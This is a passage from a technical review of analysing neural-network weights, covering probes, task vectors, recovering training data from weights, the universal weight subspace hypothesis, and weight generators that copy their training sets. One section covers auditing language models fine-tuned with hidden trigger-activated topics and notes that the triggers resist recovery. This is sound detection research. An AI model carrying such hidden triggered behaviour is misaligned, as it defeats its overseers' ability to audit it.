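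The refined probe works without the base model, which may be unavailable. Starting W\* at the average of the fine-tuned models instead of at the base changed accuracy by at most 0.32 points. The method does require knowing which models belong to the same tree. For the three transformer trees, a standard clustering algorithm sorted all 2,988 models correctly from their weights alone. Sorting mistakes would reduce the probe's accuracy, which fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points when 5 per cent of a tree's training models came from other trees.

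### Naming categories that the metanetwork has never seen

Model Jungle also contains 10,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Each was trained on 5 to 10 photographs of a single category, such as a breed of dog. Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX to map each adapter to the vector for its category's name in CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors. They could then compare an adapter with any name, including names absent from ProbeX's training.

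ProbeX picked the right category 89.8 per cent of the time when choosing among 30 unseen categories, and 50.5 per cent of the time among 150. Chance would give 3.3 and 0.7 per cent. In Shin and colleagues' runs, MVProbe scored 97.1 per cent on the 150-category test and the refined displacement probe scored 98.5 per cent. Both scores are probably slightly too high, because Shin and colleagues used other adapters from largely the same "unseen" categories to decide which version of each metanetwork to keep.

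This goes further than recognising items from a fixed list, because the metanetwork must have learned how directions in weight space correspond to meanings. But the result may depend on the kind of model. In preliminary experiments, Horwitz and colleagues used the same approach to match the image classifiers to category names, and it failed for unseen categories. They suggest that Stable Diffusion is easier because some of its layers already connect text with images.

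### Adding and editing differences

Someone who has a weight difference can also add it to a model and see what happens. Ilharco and co-workers called the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" found that adding a task vector (the weight change from fine-tuning on a task) to a model steers it towards the task, and subtracting the vector steers it away. This is causal evidence, which predictions from weights don't provide.

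The effects of two task vectors add up in a model that is linear in its weights, but they may not in a network with several layers. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x and the base weights are (1, 1). The task vector (1, 0) raises the output from x to 2x, and so does (0, 1). Adding both gives weights of (2, 2) and an output of 4x, whereas adding the two effects would give 3x. Shin and colleagues describe several later methods for merging models that try to reduce such interference between task vectors. One can use a task vector without understanding it, because the person who made it already knows what the training data were.

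Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, instead looked for meaningful directions across a large family of adapters. They generated sets of images of about 65,000 artificial people and trained a rank-1 adapter on each set, so that each adapter makes a Stable Diffusion model produce one particular face. Written out as a list, each adapter has about 100,000 numbers. They then proceeded as follows:

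1. Find the 1,000 directions along which the adapters vary most, and describe each adapter by its position along them.
2. Label each adapter with attributes of the person, such as gender or the size of the eyes. The labels come from the photograph on which the artificial person was based.
3. Fit a flat boundary between the adapters that have an attribute and those that don't.
4. To edit a person, move that person's adapter at right angles to the boundary.

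The edited adapter is a new model that produces the same person with the attribute changed. Dravid and colleagues compared this with adding the attribute to the text prompt and with Concept Sliders, an existing editing method. They scored how well each method preserved the person's identity. For changing the eyes, their method scored 0.72, prompting 0.52 and Concept Sliders 0.53. The scores for changing gender were closer, at 0.45, 0.39 and 0.33 respectively.

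An attribute of the training images corresponds roughly to a straight line in this part of weight space, and moving along the line changes that attribute. All the adapters share one base model, one training procedure and one subject, human faces, although Dravid and colleagues report similar results for dog breeds and types of car. The method also finds only attributes that someone has labelled. If most of the people labelled male also had beards, moving along the "male" direction would probably also add a beard, much as the lipstick detector discussed earlier relied on people's eyes.

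### Finding text that would cause the same change

If a developer publishes a base model and a fine-tuned model but not the fine-tuning data, the difference between their weights might help to identify the data. The attack on image classifiers described earlier adjusts pixels gradually until they explain the weights. This doesn't work for text, because words can't be adjusted gradually. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches a large public collection for text that would have changed the weights in a similar way. It assumes that the searcher has both sets of weights and knows the optimiser and the number of training steps.

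Their method, SELECT, first uses the fine-tuned model to label each document in the collection. It then computes how training on that document would change the model's last layer, at several points on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights. It picks documents one at a time so that their combined effect points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. The simpler approach of choosing the documents that individually match best produces many near-duplicates.

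Morris and colleagues tested the selected text by training a new copy of the base model on it. In sorting news articles into four topics, the new model reached 80.1 per cent accuracy when trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen by SELECT, 65.6 per cent with random passages, and 48.0 per cent with the individually best-matching passages. The original fine-tuned model scored 88.3 per cent. On a task with 14 classes, accuracy rose from 40.2 per cent with random passages to 59.9 per cent with SELECT, still far below the original model's 88.0 per cent.

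The fine-tuned model also labelled the random passages, so much of the performance comes from running that model, not from analysing its weights. The weight analysis contributes the improvement over random selection.

Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned two small Llama models on web pages and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better and is 1 for perfect prediction. The 3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 3.31 after training on random text, 2.30 on text chosen by SELECT and 2.01 on the original text. For the 1-billion-parameter model, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing the text with the lowest perplexity, which uses no gradients, did nearly as well at 2.63.

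The selected text was also barely more similar to the real training data than random text was. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the measured distance in meaning was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random text, and the overlap in vocabulary was 85.0 and 85.1 per cent respectively. SELECT found text that partly substitutes for the training data by pushing the model in a similar direction, but it did not recover the data itself.

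### Training a model to describe its own change

A person who wants to know what fine-tuning did to a language model would ideally get the answer in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to supply it, with a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. Correct descriptions of real weight differences are scarce, so they begin with the description and create a weight difference to match:

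1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA, and have a language model answer everyday questions with references to it.
2. Fine-tune the base model on these answers. The resulting weight difference has a known correct description, "the NBA". Repeat this for thousands of topics.
3. Create one further adapter, the interpreter. Attach it to each fine-tuned model in turn, ask "What topic were you trained on?" and train the interpreter so that the model outputs the correct topic. The weight differences stay fixed.
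4. Attach the finished interpreter to a fine-tuned model that was not part of its training, and ask the same question.

In steps 3 and 4, the layer uses W₀ + Δᵢ + D, where Δᵢ is the weight difference of model i and D is the interpreter's contribution to the layer. The interpreter and Δᵢ therefore operate together inside the same model, whereas a metanetwork would take Δᵢ as an input.

For the first of two tests, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 models with rank-1 adapters and held back 100 for testing. Each model referred to its topic only if the user's message began with a secret trigger, a code whose first three digits varied between models. Without the trigger, its training kept its answers close to the base model's. In the second test, each model learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline without containing it, and the interpreter had to produce the headline.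 One headline was about a dragon boat race at a summer festival in Vancouver.

Another language model compared each answer with the correct one on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). These are the average scores for two models with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B:

| Method | Hidden topic, Qwen | Hidden topic, Gemma | News headline, Qwen | News headline, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
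| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask 20 questions and guess from the answers | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Ask 20 questions with the secret trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 | – | – |
| Ask for a news story and summarise it | – | – | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |

On hidden topics, the interpreter did about as well as someone who already knew the trigger, and far better than someone who didn't. Goel and colleagues also let an agent based on GPT-5.1 question both the base and fine-tuned models. The agent did worse than the fixed list of 20 questions, and allowing it 100 queries to the Qwen model barely helped. The interpreter's advantage was smaller for headlines, where asking for a news story revealed most of the answer.

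The interpreter needed many training examples. On Qwen3-4B, its average score for hidden topics rose from 3.24 with 72 training models to 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165. It also worked on some models that differed from the training examples. When the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message, the score was still 4.58. The interpreter trained on rank-1 adapters also worked on adapters of up to rank 64. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights, the score was 4.58 on Gemma but only 2.75 on Qwen.

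The interpreters failed on kinds of change they weren't trained on. An interpreter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on news headlines with Qwen, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Asking the model directly gave similar scores. Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to their small, unvaried training data, which is plausible but untested. A real fine-tuned model usually differs from its base in many ways at once, and whoever examines it may not know which kind of change to look for.

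Interpreters trained to report the trigger instead of the topic also failed, getting none of 100 triggers right on any of the five models tested. This is no better than guessing, since a random guess at a three-digit code would be right about once in a thousand attempts. Goel and colleagues suspect that triggers are harder to recover because a model can detect a trigger without being able to produce it, just as one can check a password without being able to work it out.

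To reveal a topic, the interpreter may only need to set off some version of the hidden behaviour without its trigger, so that the topic shows up in the answer. That would fit both its success with topics and its failure with triggers. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the interpreter responds to the weights or to the model's internal activity as it runs. Either way, it outputs a prediction in words, without explaining how the new weights produce the behaviour.

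### What the difference leaves out

Even a full description of a weight difference would explain only part of what a fine-tuned model does. Suppose a network computes a·relu(wx). In the base model, w = 5 and a = 0, so the output is always 0. Fine-tuning changes only a, from 0 to 1. The network now computes 5·relu(x), but the 5 comes from the base model and isn't in the weight difference. If w had been −5, the same weight difference would have produced a network that responds only to negative inputs.

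Goel and colleagues cite a growing body of work suggesting that fine-tuning often adjusts abilities the base model already has instead of creating new ones. A small weight difference could therefore switch on a complicated ability whose workings are all in the base model's weights.

The limitation matters most for anyone checking a model for hidden behaviour. If the base model already had the behaviour and fine-tuning didn't change it, subtracting the base model's weights removes the evidence. Goel and colleagues suggest that one could attach an interpreter to the base model and ask which of the model's behaviours its creators would find most concerning, but they have not tried this.

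## Do networks trained on different tasks share a small set of weight directions?

The face adapters in the previous section vary along shared directions, but they all have the same base model and subject. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues make a much broader claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (December 2025, revised October 2026), that networks with the same architecture use nearly the same few directions whatever their training data. They analysed more than 1,200 models and write that networks converge to shared subspaces "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". A subspace contains every vector made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions, so two directions give a plane. According to the hypothesis, each layer of an architecture has its own small subspace.

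### How the method finds directions

The procedure is a form of principal component analysis and works on one layer at a time:

1. Take the layer's weight matrix from every model and stack the matrices. Their neurons must already be in matching order.
2. Choose which side of the matrix to compress. (In the paper's terms, each side is a mode.) For the input side, treat every row of every matrix as a separate data point.
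3. Subtract the average row from all of them.
4. Find the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.
5. Keep the leading directions, either a fixed number or enough to account for a chosen share of the variance.
6. Describe each model by the positions of its rows along those directions.

Adding the average row back gives an approximate copy of each original matrix. The method can also compress both sides, subtracting the average matrix instead of the average row.

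Suppose model A's layer has the rows (1, 1) and (−2, −2), and model B's has the rows (3, 3) and (−2, −2). The four rows average to (0, 0) and are all multiples of (1, 1), so one direction describes both models exactly. Each row still has its own coefficient, so model A requires two, 1 and −2, and model B requires 3 and −2.

### What "16 directions" means

Kaushik and colleagues often keep 16 directions, but describing a model still takes more than 16 numbers. A 768 × 768 matrix, a common size in vision transformers, has 589,824 weights. Compressing one side to 16 directions leaves 16 coefficients for each of the 768 rows, or 12,288 in total. Compressing both sides to 16 would leave 256.

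The paper reports that its method stores 500 vision transformers in about a hundredth of the memory. Compressing only one side of each weight matrix would save about that much. A standard vision transformer has 12 blocks, each with four 768 × 768 matrices and two 768 × 3,072 matrices. Reducing one side of every square matrix and the longer side of the others to 16 directions leaves about 885,000 coefficients per model, 1/96 of the number of weights in those matrices.

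The 16 directions describe variation among the rows of the weight matrices. The 500 models supply 384,000 rows, 768 from each model's 768 × 768 matrix, so the result does not show that the models differ in only 16 ways. It does show that the rows are surprisingly similar. If they were independent random draws, the leading 16 of 768 directions would account for just over 2 per cent of the variance.

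### Models fine-tuned from one base

The evidence is strongest for families of fine-tuned models. Kaushik and colleagues took about 500 vision transformers from Hugging Face without filtering them, computed 16 directions per layer, and rebuilt models from those directions. Rebuilding lowered accuracy from 94.4 to 94.1 per cent for models from the collection, and from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent for five models from outside it.

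The project page *The UNIVERSAL Weight SUBSPACE HYPOTHESIS* describes this pattern as holding despite random initialisations. In December 2025, a commenter called modeless disputed this in the Hacker News thread *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), objecting that the 500 transformers are fine-tuned versions of one base model, so their resemblance should surprise nobody.

This is an anonymous forum comment, but the paper's list of models largely supports it. Many of the names contain "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a widely used pretrained model. Others, such as "vit-lr-0.001" and "vit-dropout-0.3", look like repeated runs with one setting changed. The paper's 50 Llama models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, and dozens of its 177 GPT-2 models come from one user's project.

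Fine-tuned models can share directions just because they share a base model. When the method compresses one side, step 3 removes only an average row, so most of the base model's matrix remains in every model. Suppose the base matrix has the rows (4, 0) and (−4, 0). Fine-tuning on one task changes them to (4, 0.1) and (−4, −0.1), and fine-tuning on another changes them to (4, −0.1) and (−4, 0.1). The direction (1, 0) then accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the variance, and keeping only that direction turns both models back into the base model.

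Compressing both sides doesn't avoid the problem, because the method then subtracts the average matrix, which is close to the base model's, and adds it back when rebuilding a model.

The high accuracy of the rebuilt transformers may therefore come mostly from the base model. Kaushik and colleagues left the first and last layers out of the decomposition, so each rebuilt model presumably also kept its own classifier. A useful control would combine the base model's middle layers with each fine-tuned model's own first and last layers. If these hybrids were almost as accurate as the rebuilt models, the 16 directions would explain little of the accuracy. The paper plots a reference curve for models with independent subspaces, but fine-tuned copies of one model are unlikely to have independent subspaces.

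The 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B are better evidence because an adapter stores only what fine-tuning changed. Each adapter has rank 16 and was trained on a different language task. Kaushik and colleagues decomposed the adapters' two thin matrices, A and B, separately, using 8,000 vectors per layer for each. They found most of the variance in 16 or fewer directions in every layer. Adapters rebuilt from the leading directions worked well, even on tasks that had not contributed to the directions, and did much better than adapters rebuilt from the remaining directions.

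So fine-tuning on many different tasks seems to change this model along common directions. The result is weaker evidence about other models, because all 500 adapters receive inputs from the same Mistral network. Gradient updates are built from a layer's inputs, so if those inputs have a few dominant directions, the rows of A should too.

The adapters' starting values might also contribute to the shared directions in A, which starts at random. If the 500 training runs used the same random seed, every adapter in a given layer began with the same 16 rows in A, and 16 directions would capture those rows before any learning. Adapters trained from different seeds would show whether the starting values matter. They can't explain the shared directions in B, because B doesn't start at random.

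Kaushik and colleagues also note that different pairs of A and B can have the same product, so their analysis describes the stored matrices rather than the weight change BA. They say that decomposing BA directly would avoid this ambiguity.

### Networks with separate random starts

To test whether the directions depend on a shared starting point, Kaushik and colleagues used nine ResNet-50s trained from scratch. The training sets included everyday photographs, medical scans, faces and house numbers. They rebuilt five of the networks without further training, once using directions found with the network's own weights included and once with those weights left out. The original five averaged 81.0 per cent accuracy.

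| Share of variance kept | Accuracy, own weights included | Accuracy, own weights left out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| 70% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 80% | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| 90% | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| 95% | 80.9 | 80.9 |

When the directions capture 80 per cent of the variance, it makes little difference whether the rebuilt network was used to find them. These networks have no common base model, so the directions must come from something else they share.

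But this subspace is much smaller than the one in the transformer experiments. Each filter in a convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, or kernel, for every input channel. The ResNet analysis treats each kernel as one data point, so a 3 × 3 kernel has only nine entries. Most of a ResNet-50's convolutional layers have 1 × 1 kernels, which contain a single number and cannot be compressed. The experiment therefore doesn't examine how these networks combine channels.

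Even within those nine dimensions, the kernels are far more regular than chance would produce. In random kernels, each direction would hold about 11 per cent of the variance, so reaching 80 per cent would take eight directions. A related experiment with the same threshold used 2.1 million coefficients. A ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3 × 3 kernels, so the trained networks needed fewer than two directions per kernel on average.

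Two other experiments used networks with mostly or entirely separate starts. For 20 StyleGAN2 image generators, the method again compressed 3 × 3 kernels, this time keeping 90 per cent of the variance. The average image-quality score hardly changed, but pixels in the rebuilt generators' images typically differed from the originals by about a tenth of the full brightness range.

The other experiment used 20 small networks that each generate one three-dimensional shape. It is the most relevant here because Kaushik and colleagues compressed full weight matrices. They kept 95 per cent of the variance, and the average error of the generated shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087. Keeping that much variance keeps the rebuilt weights close to the originals, whether it takes few directions or many, so the small error is not in itself evidence that the networks share a small subspace.

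Kaushik and colleagues describe the ResNet result as something like a lower bound, because the collection of models scored very low (0.018) on their measure of suitability. The score depends on the number of models and on the spectral exponent α, which they take as a sign of training quality. They also suggest that each architecture has an ideal subspace and that better-trained models get closer to it, but they have not tested this. These additions make the hypothesis hard to refute, since one can always blame a poor result on the collection of models.

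### What the theory assumes

The paper includes a theorem about how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. The error from having too few tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for T tasks, so four times as many tasks halve it. As Kaushik and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't imply that the tasks share a small subspace. If the tasks had little in common, more data would only improve the estimate of directions that capture little.

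The theorem also concerns the functions that networks compute. To connect it to weights, Kaushik and colleagues assume that every model stays near one set of reference weights θ₀, where its output is approximately linear in the weights:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here the gradient is with respect to the weights. In this setting, the main directions in which the weights vary correspond to those in which the functions vary. The setting is a reasonable idealisation of models fine-tuned lightly from one base, but it does not describe networks with separate random starts. The method also departs from it by treating each side of a matrix separately and subtracting an average row. Kaushik and colleagues therefore call the analysis "conditional motivation", not a proof of universality.

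A second theorem covers independently trained networks, but under stronger assumptions. It assumes that each layer's leading weight directions match the main directions of variation in that layer's inputs. Kaushik and colleagues say that establishing this for general networks is an open problem. The theorem also assumes that if two networks have the same leading directions in one layer, the inputs to their next layers have the same covariance (how the inputs vary together).

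Reordering neurons breaks the last assumption. If a network is copied with the neurons of its first hidden layer in a different order, the first layer's input directions stay the same, because both networks receive the pixels in the same order. But the second layer receives its inputs in a different order, so their covariance matrix generally differs. The theorem can apply only to networks whose neurons already correspond, and separate training does not provide that correspondence.

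### Recurring patterns in convolutional networks

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained versions of VGG, an older type of image network, and studied the spatial patterns in the filters separately from the weights that combine channels.

The eigenvectors of the spatial patterns are the directions along which the kernels vary most. Every layer except the first had much the same set of eigenvectors. The set was also similar for kernels 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These patterns can be compared across networks without alignment, because the top-left corner of a kernel is the same position in every network.

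Guth and Ménard then fixed the spatial filters in advance, using five of the recurring patterns and their negatives, and trained only the weights that combine channels. The networks kept most of their performance. Together with the ResNet-50 results, this is good evidence that image networks trained separately share a few spatial patterns.

Channels are harder to compare because their order depends on the random initialization. Guth and Ménard ran two networks on the same images and found the rotation that brought one network's responses at a given layer closest to the other's. They applied this rotation to the next layer's weights, computed the eigenvectors of both networks, and compared them by cosine similarity. Random directions in d dimensions typically have a similarity of 1/√d, and Guth and Ménard treated five times that as clearly significant.

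Two networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds had very similar leading channel directions. Networks trained on different datasets also matched well over a range of layers, even when trained on two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The similarity faded towards the final layers, where the weights have to become specific to the classes.

The update rule should produce some of this similarity, because the two layers receive similar inputs after the rotation. The rotation also requires running the networks on data, so the shared channel directions cannot be read from the weights alone. The result supports a limited version of the universality claim, for one type of architecture trained on natural images.

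### Another way to count dimensions

Zeng and colleagues used a different measure, intrinsic dimension, to compare collections of weights with collections of images. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways to move from a data point while staying among points like it. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one can move only along the circle, but principal component analysis needs two directions to describe them.

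A standard estimator, by Levina and Bickel, uses the distances from each point to its k nearest neighbours. It relies on the fact that in a space of many dimensions, most of the volume of a ball lies near its surface, so a point's nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. With distances T₁ to Tₖ, the estimate at one point is

(k − 1) / Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ)

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. For k = 3 and neighbours at distances 8, 9 and 10, this gives about 6. For distances 9.8, 9.9 and 10, it gives about 66.

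An intrinsic dimension of 100 for a model zoo would not contradict a finding of 16 shared directions. The estimator treats each whole network as a point, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' method treats each row of a weight matrix as a point. If models share 16 input directions, each row of a 768 × 768 matrix still has 16 coefficients that can vary, which gives 12,288 for the whole matrix, far more than 100. A zoo can also have a low intrinsic dimension without its rows sharing a small subspace, if the networks lie along a curve that bends through many directions. The two papers also studied different collections of networks, and most of those in Zeng and colleagues' collection came from separate training runs.

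### Where the task information is

A direction that every model uses to the same extent can't reveal which task a model learned. In the first example above, both models respond only to the sum of their inputs but differ in what each neuron does with that sum. The task information must be in the coefficients, the directions the method discards, or the layers it leaves out.

There is good evidence that the coefficients hold much of the information specific to a task. Kaushik and colleagues fixed shared directions taken from existing vision models and learned only the coefficients for new tasks, so they trained about 10,000 parameters instead of 86 million. Accuracy was close to that of full training on CIFAR-100 (90.1 against 92.8 per cent) and on photographs of food (89.1 against 90.7 per cent). It was much lower on flowers (90.1 against 98.8 per cent), so the shared directions leave out something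 that matters for that task.

The method ranks directions by variance, not by their importance for a task, so the directions it discards can matter. In the example with a shared base model, the discarded direction accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of the variance but contained all the information about the task. Consistent with this, Shin and colleagues found that subtracting the base model's weights usually made it easier to predict what a fine-tuned model had learned.

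Guth and Ménard trained convolutional networks on ImageNet photographs with randomly assigned labels, which the networks could only memorise. The spatial patterns were almost the same as with the true labels, so they contain very little information about the task. The channel directions were mostly different. On a scale from 0 for a randomly rotated copy to 1 for about the best match that the number of neurons allows, their similarity between networks trained on true and random labels was about 0.2. Two networks trained on different sets of random labels were much more alike, at least up to the fifth layer. The channel directions therefore depend much more on whether the labels can be learned from general features of the images or only memorised than on which random label each image received.

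## Do generative models learn the distribution of trained weights or copy their examples?

If networks trained on one task share regularities in their weights, a generative model might learn those regularities and produce more working networks without training them on the task, much as image generators learn from photographs and then produce new images. Piven and colleagues describe the goal as sampling networks instead of training them, ideally for a chosen dataset, architecture or domain. They cite a 2026 position paper in which Zhangyang Wang, Peihao Wang and Kai Wang argue that weight space should be a "first-class generative AI modality". *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) lists practical uses, such as better starting points for training on a new task and ways to estimate how uncertain a prediction is.

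A generator that copies its training networks offers little of this, because whoever trained it already has the originals. The copies would still do well on the task, so high accuracy doesn't rule out copying.

### Four weight generators

Zeng and colleagues examined whether four generative models of weights copy their training examples. Three are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise added to training examples. They generate an output by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

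Hyper-Representations is the exception. Schürholt and co-workers had built autoencoders to summarise networks, and in 2022 they used the decoder from this kind of autoencoder to produce new networks. They estimated how the summaries of the most accurate classifiers were distributed, drew a new summary from that estimate, and decoded it into weights. The estimate places a bump of probability on each known summary and adds up the bumps. In the simplest version of this technique, drawing a new summary means picking a known one at random and shifting it by a random amount, which is typically larger when the bumps are wider. The outputs are therefore near-copies unless the bumps are wide.

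G.pt (Peebles et al., 2022) takes a network's current weights and a target loss, and outputs weights that should achieve that loss. Its training data were millions of checkpoints, each paired with its test loss. Given random weights and a very low target loss, it is meant to replace a whole training run with a single update.

HyperDiffusion (Erkoç and co-workers, 2023) generates three-dimensional shapes. Each network in its training set stores one shape. The network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs whether the point lies inside the shape, so a new set of weights can describe a new shape.

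For p-diff (2024), Kai Wang and co-workers took a trained image classifier, trained it for one more pass over the data, and saved 300 checkpoints at consecutive steps. They then trained an autoencoder to compress the checkpoints and a diffusion model to generate the compressed versions.

Zeng and colleagues tested each generator in its main published setting:

| Generator | Training networks | Output |
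|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | Classifiers of house numbers, from separate random starts | A complete small classifier |
| G.pt | Checkpoints from 10,228 training runs on handwritten digits | A complete classifier with about 8,000 weights |
| HyperDiffusion | 2,749 networks, each storing one aeroplane | A network with about 37,000 weights that stores a shape |
| p-diff | 300 checkpoints from one run of a ResNet-18 | 2,048 weights in two layers of that ResNet |

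The ResNet has about 11 million weights, so p-diff generates roughly one in 5,000 of them and leaves the rest as they were.

### Why a close reconstruction can still fail

An autoencoder can reproduce a network's weights almost exactly and still return a much worse network. For example, two neurons that both compute relu(x), with outgoing weights 10 and −9.9, together output 0.1·relu(x). If the autoencoder returns 9.9 and −10, each weight is off by about 1 per cent, but the output becomes −0.1·relu(x), which has the wrong sign. Moving both weights up by 0.1 would put them at the same distance from the originals, but would only triple the output, to 0.3·relu(x).

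Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025), in *Structure Is Not Enough*, found that autoencoders trained to minimise this distance have low reconstruction error, but the reconstructed networks perform worse than the originals. They added a behavioural loss, which runs the original and reconstructed networks on the same inputs and penalises differences between their outputs. They report that the two losses work much better together, both for reconstructing networks and for generating them. Because the behavioural loss needs these inputs, an autoencoder trained with it no longer learns from weights alone.

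Zeng and colleagues had the same problem when they tested Hyper-Representations. Passing a classifier through the method's autoencoder lowered the classifier's accuracy, so anything the decoder produced differed from every original network. They therefore compared the generated networks with reconstructions of the training networks, to avoid mistaking the decoder's errors for novelty.

### Distance to the nearest training network

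For each generated network, Zeng and colleagues measured the straight-line distance in weight space to the nearest training network. They compared this with the distance from each training network to its own nearest neighbour. G.pt had learned from reordered copies of its training networks, so for G.pt they tried every order of the neurons before choosing the nearest match. The average distances were:

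| Generator | From a generated network to the nearest training network | From a training network to the nearest other one |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 8.1 | 50.0 |
| G.pt | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| HyperDiffusion | 7.0 | 109.5 |
| p-diff | 5.4 | 0.3 |

In HyperDiffusion, 94.4 per cent of outputs were within a distance of 10 of some training network, although all the training networks were more than 50 apart. A newly trained network would be about as far from the training networks as they are from each other. Hyper-Representations shows the same pattern, and G.pt shows a weaker version.

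HyperDiffusion copied nearly its whole training set. When Zeng and colleagues used it to generate 20,000 networks and matched each to the nearest training network, only 129 of the 2,749 training networks had no match. When they did the same with 50,000 networks from G.pt, 4,872 of the 10,228 training networks had no match.

Networks with similar weights can behave differently, as the example with two neurons shows, so Zeng and colleagues also compared behaviour. HyperDiffusion's aeroplanes differed from their nearest training aeroplanes only in details such as the edges of the wings. Classifiers from Hyper-Representations gave the same answer as their nearest training classifier on 98.5 per cent of test images, while training classifiers agreed with their nearest neighbours on 75.6 per cent. For G.pt, the figures were 98.2 and 97.9 per cent. The G.pt comparison is not very informative, because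 two digit classifiers that are each 94.5 per cent accurate must agree on at least 89 per cent of images.

### Noise as a competitor

A generator that makes slightly altered copies of its training examples might still be useful if its alterations were better than random ones. To test this, Zeng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of networks from the training set and compared the results with the generators' outputs.

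For the classifiers, Zeng and colleagues measured novelty by the overlap in errors, the same measure they used to test whether the autoencoder respects symmetry. They compared each network with every training network and kept the highest overlap, so a low value means that the network makes different mistakes from all of them. Adding noise lowers the overlap but also lowers accuracy. They therefore chose the amount of noise that made the noisy networks about as novel as the generated ones, then compared the accuracy of the two groups.

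The noisy networks were often at least as accurate as those from G.pt and Hyper-Representations. For HyperDiffusion, the researchers compared shapes by the average distance from points on one surface to the nearest points on the other. Generated shapes and shapes from noisy networks did not differ significantly in quality or in distance from the training shapes. Adding noise takes a fraction of a second and requires no generator.

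### Why p-diff looked different

P-diff's outputs were more accurate than both its training checkpoints and noisy checkpoints with the same overlap in errors. They were also much further from the nearest training checkpoint than the training checkpoints were from one another.

A p-diff output that is 5.4 from its nearest training checkpoint could be near the average of the checkpoints, even though each checkpoint is only about 0.3 from its own nearest neighbour. That neighbour is usually the checkpoint just before or after it, because the checkpoints come from consecutive training steps. Over the whole run, two checkpoints are 6.9 apart on average. The centre of a cloud of points is closer to the points than they typically are to one another, by a factor of about √2, so the average of these checkpoints is about 4.9 from each of them.

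Zeng and colleagues found that the generated values for individual weights clustered around the average of the training values. They then compared p-diff with two simple substitutes. One averaged the weights of 16 randomly chosen checkpoints. The other fitted a bell curve to the training values of each weight and drew a new value from it. Both closely matched p-diff in accuracy and in overlap of errors.

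Averaging also explains the higher accuracy. In the last stage of training, each update depends on a small random batch of examples, so the weights jitter around a good solution. If the jitter in 16 checkpoints were independent, averaging the checkpoints would reduce it to a quarter of its size. Engineers already average checkpoints to improve models, without a generator.

To see how small the region is, Zeng and colleagues trained 20 ResNets from scratch with different seeds, to a similar accuracy. The average distance between these networks was 46.1, compared with 6.9 between p-diff's training checkpoints and 6.3 between those checkpoints and p-diff's outputs. Part of the 46.1 may come from neuron order, which differs between separate runs. Even so, 300 checkpoints from one run contain almost no information about how separately trained networks vary, so a generator trained on them could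 not learn that variation.

### Attempts to stop the copying

Image diffusion models also copy when they have too few examples, and several changes are known to reduce this. Zeng and colleagues tried these changes on the other three generators. They stopped training earlier and made the generators larger or smaller. To discourage the generators from fitting their training sets too exactly, they also randomly switched off some of the generators' neurons and added noise to the weights they were trained on.

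None of the changes made the outputs substantially more novel without making them worse. Training Hyper-Representations for a third of the usual time lowered the accuracy of its outputs from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent and moved them no further from the training set. A version of G.pt with fewer layers produced networks that were as far from the training set as real ones, but their accuracy fell from 94.0 to 86.6 per cent. A narrower HyperDiffusion came closest to success. Its outputs were 22.5 from the nearest training network instead of 7.0, which is still far below 109.5, and its shapes were the worst of any version. Even this narrower model had 0.8 billion parameters, and its training set contains only about 101 million numbers, so it had enough capacity to store the whole set.

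Zeng and colleagues added one randomly reordered copy of each network to HyperDiffusion's training set and doubled the training time, and the generator stopped producing recognisable shapes. With three or more reorderings, its training did not converge. Random reordering destroys the correspondence between neurons in different networks. Piven and colleagues list HyperDiffusion among the methods that construct their training networks to have this correspondence.

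The number of examples alone does not explain the copying. Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary image diffusion model on 2,749 photographs of flowers, the same number of examples as HyperDiffusion had, and searched for copies with a copy-detection program. The model produced new flowers that were no more similar to the training photographs than those photographs were to each other. When trained on only 100 or 500 photographs, it often reproduced its training images or their mirror images.

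In this comparison, the generator differs as well as the data. Researchers have spent years adapting image models to images, for example by applying the same filters across the whole picture, but HyperDiffusion has no similar adaptation to weights. Zeng and colleagues also found that collections of weights have a higher intrinsic dimension than collections of images, but they leave open whether this causes the copying. They suggest building the symmetries of weight space into the generator instead of trying to teach it those symmetries with reordered examples.

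### Flow matching

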